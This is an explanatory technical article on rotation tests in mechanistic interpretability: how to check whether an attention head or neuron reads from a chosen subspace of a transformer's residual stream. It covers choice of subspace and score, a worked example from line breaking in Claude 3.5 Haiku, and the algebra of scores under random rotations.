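# Rotation tests: checking whether a neural network component reads from a learned subspace

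## What a rotation test is and what question it answers

A rotation test checks whether one part of a trained neural network depends on a chosen set of directions in its input. The experimenter takes a vector entering that part, rotates the portion that lies along the chosen directions, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how much a match score inside the network changes. If the part depends on those directions, the score should change more than it does under comparable rotations elsewhere. The term covers a family of interventions, with no single standard protocol. Papers in this area often use "alignment" to mean how closely two vectors point in the same direction, which is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems with human aims.

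The test belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behavior.

### Activations, the residual stream and attention heads

A neural network stores its intermediate results, called activations, as lists of numbers. A list of 768 numbers can be treated as a vector, an arrow with a length and a direction in 768-dimensional space. A subspace is a set of directions through the origin of that space. In three dimensions, a line or a plane through the origin is a subspace. A subspace's rank is the number of independent directions in it (one for a line, two for a plane), and its complement is everything at right angles to it. Every vector is the sum of a part in the subspace and a part in the complement, and the squared length of the first part is the vector's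 energy in the subspace. Researchers study subspaces largely because of the linear representation hypothesis, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarizes as the idea that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's representations.

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. The stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A component, meaning a part of the network with its own inputs and weights, reads the stream through a linear projection and writes by adding its result back in. A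 component reads from a subspace if changing the vector's content in that subspace, while keeping the rest fixed, would change the component's output.

The most important component here is the attention head, which moves information from one token position to another. For each token, the head multiplies the stream vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value (Adhikari, 2025, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*). How much token A draws on token B depends on the dot product of A's query and B's key, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product also equals the product of the vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is large when both vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when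 the angle is greater than 90 degrees. The head converts the dot products of A's query with all the tokens' keys into weights that add up to one, then uses those weights to copy over a weighted average of the tokens' values.

Elhage and colleagues point out that a head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. A head's queries can therefore depend on only a small subspace of the stream. There is some evidence that trained networks make use of this. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, documents low-rank subspaces that earlier layers write features into and later layers read from, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2.

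The slice differs from head to head, so a claim that a subspace is read has to specify which component reads it. For example, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) defines the causally relevant part of a 768-dimensional stream as the 192-dimensional subspace that the query matrices of one group of heads, the "name movers", can read. The query matrices of all the later heads together cover the entire stream, so a definition based on "the rest of the network" instead of the name movers would have excluded nothing.

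### Turning one vector and holding the other still

A rotation is a familiar example of an orthogonal map, a transformation that preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. Applying one rotation to a whole cloud of activations changes the cloud's orientation but not its shape or size. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) inserts a single fixed rotation into a transformer's residual stream between two layers. This exactly preserves the length of each vector and the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions the activity effectively occupies. It changes the direction of the vectors relative to anything that was not rotated with them, most importantly the network's weights.

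In a simple example, a pointer one unit long is fixed to a level floor and aimed east. An input arrow ten units long lies on the floor and also points east, so the dot product of the two is 10. If the arrow turns 60 degrees toward the north, it is still ten units long, but the dot product drops to 5. At 90 degrees the dot product is 0, and beyond that it becomes negative. A second pointer stands straight up from the floor. Its dot product with the arrow stays at 0 however far the arrow turns on the floor.

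The floor stands for the chosen subspace and the vertical for its complement. Swinging the arrow is enough to show that the flat pointer reads from the floor and the upright one does not. In a real network, the subspace may have dozens of dimensions in a space of thousands, and most pointers slope, so they read from both the subspace and its complement. Dependence on the subspace is then a matter of degree, and an experimenter needs control rotations to judge whether a given drop is large.

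The read vector is the network's counterpart to the pointer. It is the direction with which a component takes the dot product of its input. A neuron in an MLP layer (the other main kind of component, which works on one token position at a time) has a fixed read vector, given by its weights. An attention head has a different read vector for each token it might attend to. The read vector for token B is the direction in the stream obtained by mapping B's key back through the head's query matrix, and the attention score is the dot product of token A's stream vector with that direction.

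A rotation is informative only relative to something held fixed, so the experimenter turns only one of the two vectors. If the arrow and the flat pointer both turned through the same 60 degrees, the angle between them would not change and the match would still be 10. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues note that rotating a network's entire residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) points out that a rotated representation can still implement the same algorithm, which matters to anyone who tracks directions by their cosine similarity.

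If the experimenter rotates the stream vectors at both token positions and leaves an attention head's weights alone, the test cannot show whether the head depends on the subspace through its queries or through its keys. The two rotations do not generally cancel, because the query and key matrices differ, but their effects are combined into a single number. In the analysis that Adhikari uses, queries and keys are separate routes by which earlier layers can influence a later head. When a token attends to itself, one stream vector feeds both the query and the key, so the experimenter has to rotate only the copy that goes into one of them.

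### Why rotate instead of deleting

Deletion is the more obvious experiment. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* traces it to work by Elazar and colleagues, who found the direction along which they could decode a feature, removed that direction, and measured the change in the model's performance. Removal takes out the content, but it also shortens the vector, reduces its energy in the subspace to zero, and lowers the number of dimensions that the activations span. If a score then falls, the component may have needed the content, or it may only have received a weaker input. Many networks also rescale the stream vector before a component reads it, so deleting one part inflates all the others.

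A rotation inside the subspace avoids this particular muddle. The inside part keeps its length and its energy, the complement stays as it was, and if the experimenter applies one rotation to many inputs, the vectors span as many dimensions as before. A fall in the score cannot come from a weaker signal, since the signal is exactly as strong as it was. (Whether the network would ever produce such a vector by itself is another matter.)

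Changes to direction and changes to length have different effects in trained models. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, disturbed the same large region of the residual stream in two ways across ten instruction-tuned language models: scrambling its direction while roughly preserving its length, and halving its length while keeping its direction. Scrambling shifted the models' next-token predictions about sixty times as much. Thorough scrambling also moves a vector farther than halving does, so some of that gap may reflect the size of the disturbance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested rotation toward a chosen target instead. Turning one hidden state further toward the target raised accuracy from 54 to 85 percent on LLaMA 3.1 8B. Inserting the target itself, at anything from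 half to four times its normal length, kept accuracy between 83 and 87 percent.

A rotation is also reversible, so it destroys no information. A small check in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) illustrates this, although it applied the rotation to the backward pass during training, not to a component's input. Afterward, a frozen readout had lost accuracy while a linear probe's accuracy held steady, and realigning the representation restored the readout's access. The information was still present, but in directions the readout's fixed weights could no longer read. A rotation test deliberately creates the same situation at the input to one component.

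### Present, read, and computed with

Xu's linear probe is a very common kind of tool, and the rotation test is easiest to understand by comparison with what such probes can and cannot establish. A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. According to Barez and colleagues, work of this kind flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes linear probes as testing what information is present in hidden states. But a probe can score well by memorizing which word is which, so researchers also train probes on randomly assigned labels to see how much memorization alone can achieve.

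Even a sound probe only shows that the activations contain some content, because the researcher built the probe and it isn't part of the network. It doesn't show that any component of the network picks up that content. It also doesn't show the further claim that the network computes with the content as a particular variable, such as the number of brackets still open.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) describes a case where probes can decode information that the model appears not to use. The researchers trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on strings of nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket depends on which opening bracket is still unmatched. Probes could partly recover how deeply nested a position was and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting tree. However, removing an eight-dimensional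 subspace that carried the distance information from the residual stream reduced accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 48.5 for a random subspace of the same rank.

Sharma and colleagues then mapped the probe's directions into the space of the second layer's queries and keys and removed them. Removing eight dimensions lowered the head's attention on the correct opening bracket by 0.78, from close to 1. They infer that the attention mechanism probably uses the geometry the probes found. This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks, because they compared the drop with the small effect of the stream ablation, not with the effect of removing random directions from the same queries and keys. Also, removing a direction from a query removes everything along that direction, including content from outside the probe's subspace. Rotating the stream vector within the subspace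 before it enters the head would test more directly whether the head reads from that subspace.

Larger models show similar gaps. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks down a true/false probe for Gemma 2 9B into features using a sparse autoencoder, which expresses activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Only about 12 percent of features overlapped between those the probe weighted most and those the model's behavior was most sensitive to. Ablating features from the overlap flipped the model's output up to 27 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for features that only the probe favored and 1 percent for random ones. Conversely, in vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that replacing certain middle-layer activations flips the prediction, even though probes recover little about the count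 from them. A weak probe result therefore doesn't prove that nothing downstream depends on the activations.

The rotation test addresses the claim about reading by checking whether one component's score depends on one subspace. It needs no probe and no theory of what the subspace represents. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) instead studies reading through the weights alone. It projects each head's query weights onto a subspace and uses the size of the projection to measure how strongly the head reads from it. This method takes little compute and covers every head at once, but it measures only sensitivity in the weights. The actual score also depends on the activations and the other token, and the rotation test includes both because it rotates a real input.

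To test the claim about computation, researchers use other interventions, mainly replacing a subspace's content with the content it has on a different input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed a method of this kind in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It is easy to confuse with a rotation test because it also involves rotation. They rotate activations into a better set of coordinates, make the swap there, and rotate back, so the rotation itself disturbs nothing. ("Alignment" in their title means the pairing of variables with subspaces.) In a language model that judged whether one sentence entails another, they found a subspace that behaved in every swap like a variable for the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". Closer inspection showed that it held the identities of the two words, stored side by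 side. A head that read from that subspace could fail under rotation in the same way whether the subspace held the relation or the two identities.

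## Stating the claim and choosing the subspace and the score

The claim "this head uses that subspace" is too vague to test. The head might use the subspace to compute its queries, keys or values, and perhaps only on certain kinds of text. The claim also doesn't identify which number should change. To make it testable, an experimenter has to specify the component, the input to rotate, the subspace, the data and the score.

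Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, is a good practice case. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text has to detect when the next word won't fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) describe several attention heads that help with this, which they call boundary heads. A boundary head attends from the current token back to the previous newline when the line is nearly full. The model represents the number of characters so far at the current token and the line width at the newline, and the head has to compare the two.

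The vague claim would be that a boundary head uses the character-count subspace. Here is a testable version:

> Rotating the query-side input of boundary head 0 within the six-dimensional character-count subspace lowers the head's query-key product with the previous newline more than matched control rotations do. This holds at tokens shortly before a line break, in fixed-width prose not used to find the subspace.

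A single head may not be the natural unit, although naming one is convenient. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces and found that the pieces in attention layers typically span several heads. The boundary heads also work together, each tuned to a different distance from the end of the line. Rotating one head's input could therefore change that head's score a lot but the model's predictions very little, so the claim above is only about the head's score.

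The choice of input limits the choice of score. Rotating the value-side input changes what a head copies but not where it attends, because values don't enter the query-key product. A claim about the value side therefore needs a score based on the head's output, such as the dot product of that output with a direction a later component reads. For an MLP neuron, the natural score is the dot product of its input with its read vector, taken before the nonlinearity. Many neurons output zero whenever that product is negative, so even a large change within the negative range would not affect the output.

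The choice of data matters because a head can only respond to content present in its input. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weights may read from a subspace orthogonal to the activations on a given input, and so have no effect on that input. A rotation would then leave the score unchanged, even if the head relies heavily on the subspace for other inputs. For a boundary head, the position in the line matters too. Far from the line's end, the head's match with the newline is already poor, so a rotation could as easily improve this match as worsen it.

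### Where the subspace comes from

To find the character-count subspace, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and put them back at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150, then ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the 150 averages to find the directions along which they varied most. Six directions captured 95 percent of the variance.

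This method favors directions along which the averages differ a lot, whether or not any component reads them, so it can miss a small difference that a head depends on. The averages also reflect anything correlated with the class. In this dataset, a token can be 140 characters into a line only if the line width is at least 140, so the averages for high counts may contain some information about width. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a PCA subspace may also hold unrelated features. They consider this less of a problem here because the character count is active almost all the time, which leaves less room for other features to share its directions.

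Probe weights are a second source. The same researchers trained a classifier with one weight vector per character count, and six directions captured 82 percent of the variance among those vectors. A classifier's weights can misrepresent where the information lies, because they lean away from noisy directions, even ones that carry much of the signal, and can use directions that the rest of the network never reads. The type of probe also matters. A linear regression predicted the character count from a single direction with an R² of 0.985, although the averages follow a curve that twists through six dimensions. The regression alone would have given a one-dimensional subspace, where a rotation test is impossible because the only orthogonal map that changes a vector is a sign flip.

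A trained causal search looks for directions that affect the model's answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* starts with a hypothesis about which answer the model should give after content is swapped between two stories. It then trains a sparse on/off mask over the singular vectors of the activations (the main directions in which they vary), favoring masks that raise the model's score for the hypothesized answer. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search serves the same purpose. These searches select for an effect on the final output by any route, so the subspace they find may affect the answer through another head, and a rotation test on the head of interest can still fail. The subspace also depends on the hypothesis used in training.

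The remaining source is the head itself. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the stream vectors at two tokens, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices, the query-key product is

$$q_A \cdot k_B = x_A^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_B = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i \cdot x_A)(v_i \cdot x_B).$$

The sum on the right comes from the singular value decomposition of the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$. Each term is a channel that multiplies the content of token A along a direction $u_i$ by the content of token B along a direction $v_i$, with a strength $\sigma_i$. The leading $u_i$ span a subspace on the query side, and the leading $v_i$ span a different one on the key side.

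*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) found that a few such channels typically account for a GPT-2 head's attention score. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) used the channels to isolate low-dimensional features that earlier components write into a token and that provably affect a later head's attention. Their method traces these features for a given prompt in a single forward pass, and they found what they call a surprising degree of coordination across heads.

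Some models add a bias to queries and keys, or use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. (This rotation is part of the model and is unrelated to the rotation test.) In these models, the product of the query and key weight matrices does not give the score. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) shows that, under mild conditions, a researcher can still construct one matrix per head that does. The paper pairs every output of an earlier component with every channel of the head and ranks the pairs by their effect on the attention weight.

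Singular vectors carry the opposite risk to probes. The head reads from its leading channels by construction, so rotating the input within them will change the score unless the activations have almost no content there. A positive result therefore mostly confirms what the algebra already implies. The channels are also ordered by the weights, not the data, and even a strong channel contributes nothing when the input has no component along it. A rotation test is more informative when the subspace comes from another source, such as the character-count averages, because the head is then not guaranteed to read from it.

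The experimenter also has to choose the rank, and different criteria can give very different answers. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. For one of these networks, an MLP, they counted how many of the first weight matrix's 128 directions they had to keep. Keeping 99 percent of the test accuracy required about 110 directions just after the network had learned the rule, but only 65 about 7,500 training steps later. Keeping the outputs within 10 percent required about 122 throughout. The network had become more confident, so the researchers could distort its outputs further before the top answer changed. Adding random noise to the directions that accuracy didn't require lowered accuracy to 71 percent, while the same noise in the directions it did require lowered it only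 to 92 percent, so a subspace that preserves nearly all the right answers can still leave out directions the network is sensitive to.

The experimenter should fit the subspace on data that the test does not use. PCA and probes fit chance patterns in the tokens they are given. The fitted subspace therefore contains more of the energy on those tokens than on fresh text, so rotations within it move the vectors farther and the result looks stronger than it is. The split should separate whole documents, because tokens from one document share vocabulary and formatting. Singular vectors of the weights need no data, but picking the channels that contribute most on the test prompts is also a form of fitting, and so is trying several ranks or heads and reporting the best. Mehendale and Chopra took a similar precaution with a timing measure, which they defined on fifteen training runs before training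 fifteen more to check it.

### What the different scores measure

The most direct score for an attention head is the raw query-key product, which transformers usually divide by the square root of the head's dimension:

$$s_{AB} = \frac{q_A \cdot k_B}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

The raw attention score on token B includes everything the head reads, inside and outside the subspace, and it changes smoothly under rotation. It doesn't show how token B compares with the other tokens. If rotating the query lowers every token's score by the same amount, the head's attention doesn't change. For a query-side rotation, the better measure is therefore the target token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. Raw scores also differ in scale between heads, so a drop of 3 may be large for one head and negligible for another.

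The attention weight does account for the competition. The head calculates it with the softmax function,

$$a_{AB} = \frac{e^{s_{AB}}}{\sum_{C} e^{s_{AC}}},$$

where C runs over all the tokens that A can attend to. The weight is closer to what the head actually does, but it flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose that a rotation on the key side lowers the score of one token by 2 and leaves the others alone. If that token had a weight of 0.99, the weight falls to 0.93. If it had a weight of 0.5, the same change takes it to 0.12. An experimenter who looked only at weights could conclude that a confident head hardly uses the subspace.

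Attention weights can also be misleading because they must sum to one. Many models have attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) cites earlier work in which the first token received 46.7 percent of the attention. When most of the weight is on the first token, the target token's weight is already small, so it can fall only slightly even if its raw score drops sharply.

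Another option is a cosine after projection. The experimenter passes both vectors through the head's weights and takes the cosine of the resulting query and key:

$$c_{AB} = \frac{q_A \cdot k_B}{\lVert q_A \rVert\,\lVert k_B \rVert}.$$

The cosine between the query and key puts heads on a common scale from −1 to 1, but it discards the vectors' lengths. The query matrix stretches some directions more than others, so rotating the stream vector can make the query longer or shorter. This change in length affects the head's attention but not the cosine.

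Other scores compare whole subspaces instead of individual vectors. Researchers use them to check whether one component writes into the directions that another reads. These scores are based on the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. Two different planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always share a line, so their first principal angle is zero and their second is the angle between the planes. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $U^\top U'$.

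Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, combine the angles into one number, the projection kernel:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2,$$

where $m$ is the dimension of each subspace and the double bars with the subscript F mean that one squares all the entries of the matrix, adds them up and takes the square root. The kernel runs from 0 for subspaces at right angles to $m$ for identical ones. If both subspaces use axes from the same orthonormal set, it equals the number of axes they share. Its floor in practice is above zero. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream have an average projection kernel of 64²/768, or about 5.3.

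The projection kernel treats all directions in a subspace equally, however strongly the weights use them. Elhage and colleagues' older composition score gives more influence to directions with large weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the two scores on pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3 percent on either score. Researchers would pick pairs to test from this top group, so the choice of score largely determines which pairs they test. The projection kernel recovered more of the connections that earlier experiments had established than the composition score did, including one between two heads that help GPT-2 small identify which of two people in a sentence received something.

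Principal angles and the projection kernel are useful for picking which heads and subspaces to test, but neither can serve as the outcome of a rotation test. Both depend only on the weights, so rotating an activation doesn't change them. Rotating the basis of the chosen subspace doesn't change them either, because a rotation within the subspace maps it onto itself.

### Scores that must fall

A rotation test can't show that a component reads from a subspace if the score would fall for any component. This happens when the experimenter computes the score from the rotated subspace alone. Suppose the score is the cosine between a token's content in the character-count subspace and the average content for a count of 42. For a token 42 characters into its line, the cosine might be near 1 before the rotation, but it averages zero over random rotations. The calculation doesn't use the head's weights,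 so the score would fall in the same way if they were all zero.

A less obvious version does include the head. The experimenter projects both the input and the head's read vector onto the subspace and takes the cosine of the two projections. Suppose the read vector is 10 units long, but its projection is only 0.01 units long. The input's projection is 5 units long and points the same way. The cosine is then 1, and a 90-degree rotation takes it to 0, which looks like complete dependence. But the subspace contributed only 0.05 to the dot product of the full vectors, so if that dot product was 40, the rotation lowers it only to 39.95.

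Dividing by the length of the projected read vector removed the information about how strongly the head reads from the subspace, which the test was meant to measure. The raw query-key product keeps this information because it uses the full vectors and the head's actual weights. One can check a score by also computing it with the weights of an unrelated head. If it falls just as far, the score was measuring the effect of the rotation and not a property of the component.

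### Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for the boundary heads, but they measured alignment, not the effect of a rotation. They used one set of probe vectors for the character count and another for the line width. In the residual stream, the two sets were weakly aligned. For example, the vector for a count of 60 was closest to the vector for a width of 60, but no cosine between the two sets exceeded about 0.25.

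They then multiplied the count vectors by a boundary head's query matrix and the width vectors by its key matrix. The highest cosines rose to about 1, and each count now best matched a slightly larger width, so the head's attention to the newline should peak a few characters before the line is full. With the weights of a random head from the same layer, almost no structure remained. Gurnee and colleagues describe the boundary head as twisting one curve of representations to line up with the other. The head's own weights do this on every input, and the researchers only measured the result.

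The contrast with the random head is good evidence that the near-perfect match is specific to boundary heads and isn't a side effect of projecting vectors into fewer dimensions. Still, the cosines compare probe vectors, not activations, and leave out everything else in the residual stream. On real text, each boundary head's attention to the newline peaked at a different distance from the line's end, as the weights had suggested. With only one of these heads, the model could not have distinguished 5 remaining characters from 17.

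Two experiments tested whether the model depends on the count subspace. In the first, the researchers set the stream's content in the leading principal components of the averages to zero at one early layer, and compared the damage with that of removing a random subspace of the same rank. Removing the count subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a newline. In the second, they used a sentence that had reached 42 characters, where the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count, at the last two tokens and in three neighboring early layers. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they confined the edit to six dimensions.

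The substitution is the stronger experiment because it replaces one plausible count with another instead of deleting the count. But both experiments changed the stream in early layers, so every later component that reads the count received the altered version, including the heads that refine it. Gurnee and colleagues did not rotate a single input to a boundary head while keeping its other inputs fixed. The weights and the model's overall behavior strongly support the claim about boundary head 0, and a rotation test would directly check the link between the two.

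### High alignment is weak evidence

A close match can also appear in networks that never learn to generalize. Mehendale and Chopra studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. They measured how well the directions that attention writes to matched the directions that the MLP layer reads from, using one-layer transformers with a 128-dimensional residual stream. For 11-dimensional subspaces, the mean cosine of the principal angles was 0.923 in the runs that generalized and 0.248 for random subspaces. In the seven runs that only memorized, it ranged from 0.839 to 0.947.

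Training probably produces this alignment almost automatically. These transformers give their answer at the last position, which always holds an equals sign, so the MLP's input there is a constant plus whatever attention adds. Training can only adjust the MLP's reading weights along directions that appear in its input, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, gradually removes their components in other directions. In the failed runs, alignment rose from 0.839 with the weakest weight decay to 0.918 with a stronger one and 0.947 with the strongest, which fits this explanation, although the last figure comes from a single run. The alignment shows that the MLP is set up to read what attention writes, but not that the network has learned to add.

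Low overlap is also inconclusive. When Mehendale and Chopra compared separately trained copies of their MLP network, the main weight subspaces overlapped no more than random ones. But after they fitted a single rotation between two copies, one copy's output layer could decode the other's hidden activity with 95.8 percent accuracy, up from 1 percent. The copies had learned the same representation in different orientations. Researchers therefore can't reuse a subspace from one trained network in another without fitting it again.

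Alignment can increase when an experimenter destroys the structure that seemed to explain it. Kim and colleagues studied patterns across token positions instead of directions in activation space, and tested whether the strongest pattern in an attention layer's output lined up with the positions' attention to the sink tokens. Their score is the fraction of that pattern's squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by the sinks' attention columns. In an ordinary one-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score averaged 0.062, which is small but about twenty times the level for a random subspace.

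Kim and colleagues tested whether the alignment arose because sink tokens carry special value vectors. They kept the attention weights and value vectors but shuffled which value went with which token. The alignment should have dropped if it depended on the sinks' own values, but it rose to 0.196, with an increase in every layer. In a second model, with an extra gate after the attention step, it rose from 0.220 to 0.510.

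A further experiment suggests that this happens because the attention weights alone produce the alignment, while the learned values partly counteract it. When the researchers replaced the learned values with an idealized set that had no preferred directions, alignment was 0.97, compared with 0.64 in the ordinary model. (They calculated these two figures without standardizing the features, so they aren't comparable with the 0.062.) This is a good reason to write down, before running a rotation test, whether the score should rise or fall.

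## How rotating one input changes the score

An attention head's query-key product is linear in each of its two inputs, so a few lines of algebra give its value after any rotation of either one. The algebra also shows how a set of random rotations differs from ablation, which removes the subspace's content instead of rotating it.

### The score after one rotation

Let $x$ be the stream vector at the token that attends and $y$ the stream vector at the token it might attend to. Let $M$ be the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ of the head's query and key matrices, with any division by the square root of the head's dimension absorbed into it. The score is then

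$$s = x^\top M y = x \cdot (My).$$

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use this structure to explain why heads attend where they do. They write each stream vector as a sum of features and multiply out, so the score becomes a sum of terms, each pairing one feature of $x$ with one feature of $y$. A rotation test only needs to split $x$ into two parts, one in the subspace and one in its complement.

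The read vector for a rotation of $x$ is $My$. For a rotation of $y$, it is $M^\top x$, the query mapped back through the key matrix. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, use this second vector to describe how a fixed query weights the tokens in a long context. The derivation is the same for either input, so the rest of this section rotates $x$.

The $k$ columns of $U$ are an orthonormal basis of the subspace. The matrix $UU^\top$ projects a vector onto the subspace, and $I - UU^\top$ projects it onto the complement. If $Q$ is a rotation in $k$ dimensions, the corresponding within-subspace rotation of the full vector is

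$$R = UQU^\top + (I - UU^\top).$$

In the first term, $U^\top$ extracts the vector's $k$ coordinates in the subspace, $Q$ rotates them, and $U$ maps them back into the full space. The second term leaves the part of the vector orthogonal to the subspace unchanged. The two parts stay orthogonal and neither changes length, so the whole vector keeps its length.

Three quantities now determine the result:

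$$a = U^\top x, \qquad b = U^\top M y, \qquad c = x^\top (I - UU^\top) M y.$$

Here $a$ is the input's content in the subspace, $b$ is the read vector's content in the subspace, and $c$ is the complement's contribution to the score. Before the rotation, the score is $c + a \cdot b$. Afterward it is

$$s' = c + (Qa) \cdot b.$$

The rotation changes only $a$. The score is highest, at $c + |a||b|$, when $a$ points in the same direction as $b$, and lowest, at $c - |a||b|$, when $a$ points in the opposite direction.

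For example, suppose $x = (2, 0, 1, 1)$, $My = (1.5, 0, 1, 0)$, and the subspace consists of the first two coordinates. Then $a = (2, 0)$, $b = (1.5, 0)$ and $c = 1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 1$. The subspace contributes $2 \times 1.5 = 3$, so the score is $3 + 1 = 4$. If the experimenter rotates $a$ by an angle $\theta$, the score becomes $1 + 3\cos\theta$, which is 2.5 at 60 degrees, 1 at 90 degrees and −2 at 180 degrees.

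In a real head, $c$ can include other feature matches that favor the same token. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Features for "Mary" at the last token matched features for "the token after Mary" at the earlier "Sue". Features for the name of an aunt or uncle also matched each other. A rotation confined to the "Mary" directions would disrupt the first match but leave the second in $c$, provided the two sets of directions are orthogonal. The head could therefore keep attending to "Sue" even though it reads from the rotated subspace.

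Constants can also end up in $c$. Kamath and colleagues found that, on a multiple-choice question, some heads favored the correct answer partly because of a query-side term that is the same for every input. Features that mark the context as a multiple-choice question strengthened this preference, and rotating them would affect only the part they added. If the model adds a bias to its queries, the dot product of that bias with the key doesn't involve $x$, so it belongs in $c$ too. Rotary position embeddings make $M$ depend on the distance between the two tokens, but the derivation still holds for any given pair.

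### The average and the spread over random rotations

An experimenter usually has no reason to prefer one rotation of the subspace over another, and can draw $Q$ uniformly from all of them, which is called a Haar rotation. The statistics paper *Moment based gene set tests* (2014) uses the fact that each column of a uniformly random rotation matrix is a uniformly random point on the unit sphere. If $a$ points along the first coordinate axis, $Qa$ is the first column of $Q$ multiplied by $|a|$. The choice of axes is arbitrary, so for any $a$, the vector $Qa$ is equally likely to be anywhere on the sphere of radius $|a|$.

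The mean and variance of the score follow from the symmetry of that sphere when $k$ is at least 2. (In one dimension there is nothing to rotate.) For every point on the sphere there is an opposite point, so the average of $Qa$ is zero. Its squared coordinates always add up to $|a|^2$, and no coordinate is special, so each one averages $|a|^2/k$. Flipping the sign of one coordinate gives another point on the sphere, so different coordinates are uncorrelated. *Marginal likelihood for parallel series* (2008) gives the matching result for random orthogonal matrices, whose entries have mean zero and variance $1/k$ in $k$ dimensions. Putting these averages into the formula for $s'$ gives

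$$\mathbb{E}[s'] = c, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[s'] = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i^2 \, \frac{|a|^2}{k} = \frac{|a|^2 |b|^2}{k}.$$

The mean equals the score the head would have if the experimenter set $a$ to zero. Averaging over random rotations therefore estimates the same quantity as zero ablation, but less efficiently, because one ablation gives $c$ directly while a finite set of rotations leaves sampling error. In the example, the average over 100 rotations would typically differ from the true mean of 1 by about 0.2.

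The standard deviation of the rotated scores is $|a||b|/\sqrt{k}$, which in the example is $3/\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.12. For a given input, it is proportional to the length of the read vector's projection onto the subspace, and it is zero if the read vector is orthogonal to the subspace. It therefore measures how strongly the component can read from the subspace.

The shape of the distribution depends on the rank. In two dimensions, scores cluster near the two extremes, because the cosine changes slowly around 0 and 180 degrees. Half of all rotations in the example move the score more than 2.12 away from 1. In three dimensions, the scores are spread evenly between the extremes, and in high dimensions they follow an approximately normal curve around $c$. If the vectors in the example kept their lengths but lay in a 64-dimensional subspace, the standard deviation would shrink from 2.12 to 0.375.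 Nearly every rotation would then give a score close to 1, so a random rotation would have almost the same effect on the raw score as ablation.

Many experimenters would naturally record how far each rotation moves the score from its original value, not from $c$. This mixes two effects:

$$\mathbb{E}[(s' - s)^2] = (a \cdot b)^2 + \frac{|a|^2|b|^2}{k}.$$

The first term is the squared effect of ablation, and the second is the variance under rotation. In the example they are 9 and 4.5, which gives a typical change of 3.67. From this figure alone, a researcher can't tell whether the subspace was adding a lot to the score or the head was merely able to read from it.

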